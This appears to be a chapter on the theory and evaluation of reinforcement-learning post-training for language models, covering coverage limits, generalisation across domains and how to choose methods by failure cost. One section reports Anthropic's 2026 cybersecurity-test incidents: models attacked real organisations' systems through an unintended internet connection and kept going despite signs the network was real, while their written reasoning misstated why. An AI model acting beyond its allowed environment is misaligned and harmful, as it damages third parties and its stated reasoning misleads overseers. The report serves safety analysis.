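When the objective includes the penalty, the best policy can make an answer at most exp(R/β) times as likely as the base model does. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the base model gives the only correct answer with probability one in a billion, the best policy gives it only about once in 45,000 attempts. A policy can therefore meet the theorem's guarantee and still almost never solve the problem.

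*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies methods closer to those in common use. If the base model gives the right answer with probability α, a simple policy-gradient method can raise this to 1 − ε, using a number of scored answers that grows in proportion to 1/α + 1/ε. Where the base model does no better than guessing, a reward for the final answer may not be enough. With 20 tokens and ten choices for each, there are 10²⁰ possible answers. A reward after every token avoids this search, because the model can find each token in about ten tries, or 200 in all. HOMER avoids the search in the long lock in much the same way, by working on one step at a time.

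Both papers assume that the model depends on its trainable parameters in a simple way, through fixed features, and that some choice of parameters gives good answers. Real training changes the whole network, so the features don't stay fixed.

Experiments are broadly consistent with this. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce a particular film quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 training steps and then learned it. A smaller model that produced it about 0.5% of the time never learned it. The two models differed in other ways too, but directly raising or lowering the probability in the same models gave similar results. Giving partial credit for similar sentences let them teach the quotation even when the base model almost never produced it.

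A base model's coverage is hard to measure. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved that a form of coverage is necessary and sufficient for the simpler strategy of drawing many answers and keeping the best. They note that nobody can estimate this coverage from data in general, because it depends on the unknown distribution behind the training text. Coverage can even get worse while the model gets better at predicting the next token, which is the usual measure of its quality. If a program can check the answers, though, a developer can draw 1,000 of them for a prompt and count how many are correct. If none are, the model's success rate on that prompt is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, and rewarding only final answers may teach it nothing.

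None of these theorems covers an agent that browses websites or runs commands for hours. They treat each complete answer as a single action, as in a contextual bandit. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (November 2026) still uses this model and describes it as one for "one-shot reasoning". An agent's later observations depend on how websites, programs and people respond to its actions, and its developer usually doesn't know those dynamics.

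### Whether the training carries over

Without a theorem, developers have to measure how far training carries over to new kinds of task. Training carries over readily within one environment. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, training a seven-billion-parameter model on easy tasks in an online shop raised its score on hard tasks there from 17.4 to 77.5. Across the study's five environments, training raised the same model's score by an average of 41 points in the environment where it trained, but by only 3.4 points in the others. Training on several environments, together or one after another, gave better overall results.

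For reasoning tasks, how much a model gains from training in other subjects depends on the subject being tested. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that maths, code and science benefited from such training, while logic, simulation and tables gained little. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found a similar pattern in a smaller set of subjects, where training in any of the four improved maths, but logic and puzzles needed training of their own. The 2025 paper suggests that base models have seen less logic than maths, which would fit the coverage theory that reinforcement learning mostly brings out what the base model can already do.

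Other results are more encouraging, at least for tasks close to maths. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on games improved algebra performance by 21.8%. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained models to find counterexamples and reported gains on four maths benchmarks that were not part of the training.

Training on one kind of task can also make a model worse at another. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that maths training raised one model's average score on puzzles from 9.07 to 24.08 but made it worse at coding. Several of these studies used models with three to seven billion parameters, so the effects may differ in the much larger models that leading companies deploy.

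A model's score can rise even if it learned nothing from the reward. In 2025, other researchers found that even random rewards could improve the maths scores of one family of models. According to Clay and colleagues, this can happen when the prompts are narrow and the model is usually right already, because training reinforces the model's most common answer. On varied prompts, random rewards made models worse.

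### A false assumption about the test itself

A test result depends on assumptions too, including some about the test's own set-up. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that one of these had been false in some of its cybersecurity tests, which asked a model to break into a machine in a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew. Models then broke into the systems of real organisations.

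Anthropic's first review, in July, covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, but it missed some runs with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, added a fourth incident, from January.

In its September account, Anthropic also withdrew part of the July explanation. It had assumed that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, as their written reasoning often stated. When researchers reran one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, its actions barely changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have inferred so much about the model's beliefs from what the model wrote.

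A direct check could have corrected the assumption about internet access, but more runs of the same tests would not have, because the same fault could affect every run. Anthropic says that validating every possible route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs in real time could have helped. A developer's list of assumptions should include that the test environment is sealed, along with the assumptions about the agent.

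### Criteria for choosing

The more harm a failure does, the more evidence a developer needs. Suppose a success gains G and a failure loses L. The method produces a net gain on average only if its failure rate is below G/(G + L). If L is ten times G, the limit is 9.1%, and 32 randomly drawn environments without a failure are enough to show at 95% confidence that the rate is below it. Langford's thirty worlds would be almost enough. If L is a thousand times G, the developer needs about 3,000 such environments.

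These numbers apply only if the developer can sample the environments where the method will be used. A lock factory or a company that runs many similar warehouses can often do this. A certificate is then usually the best choice because it works for any policy.

An algorithm with a provable guarantee is most attractive when the developer can't sample future environments but can inspect the current one. Such inspection is most realistic for engineered systems, whose designers know the possible states and which parts are random. The developer also needs to be able to run enough learning episodes. It helps to try random actions first. If they sometimes earn a reward that helps identify the right choices, an ordinary algorithm may be enough. If they never do, and nobody can supply partial rewards, a method that explores systematically is worth the extra effort.

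A fallback, such as stopping the vehicle or calling a person, makes failure less harmful. If it reduces the loss from a thousand times the gain to ten times, the number of tests needed falls from about 3,000 to 32. The developer still has to test whether the fallback works in time. Seldonian algorithms also need a fallback because they may return no policy.

For the blood thinner, this suggests having a doctor approve each dose, then running a randomised trial. For the block of shares, the developer could put a hard limit on the size of each order and have a trader ready to take over. A language-model agent needs a sealed environment with a tested seal, and a person's approval before any irreversible action. If failure would be very damaging and the developer can't check the assumptions, sample future environments or arrange a fallback, the method isn't ready for use.
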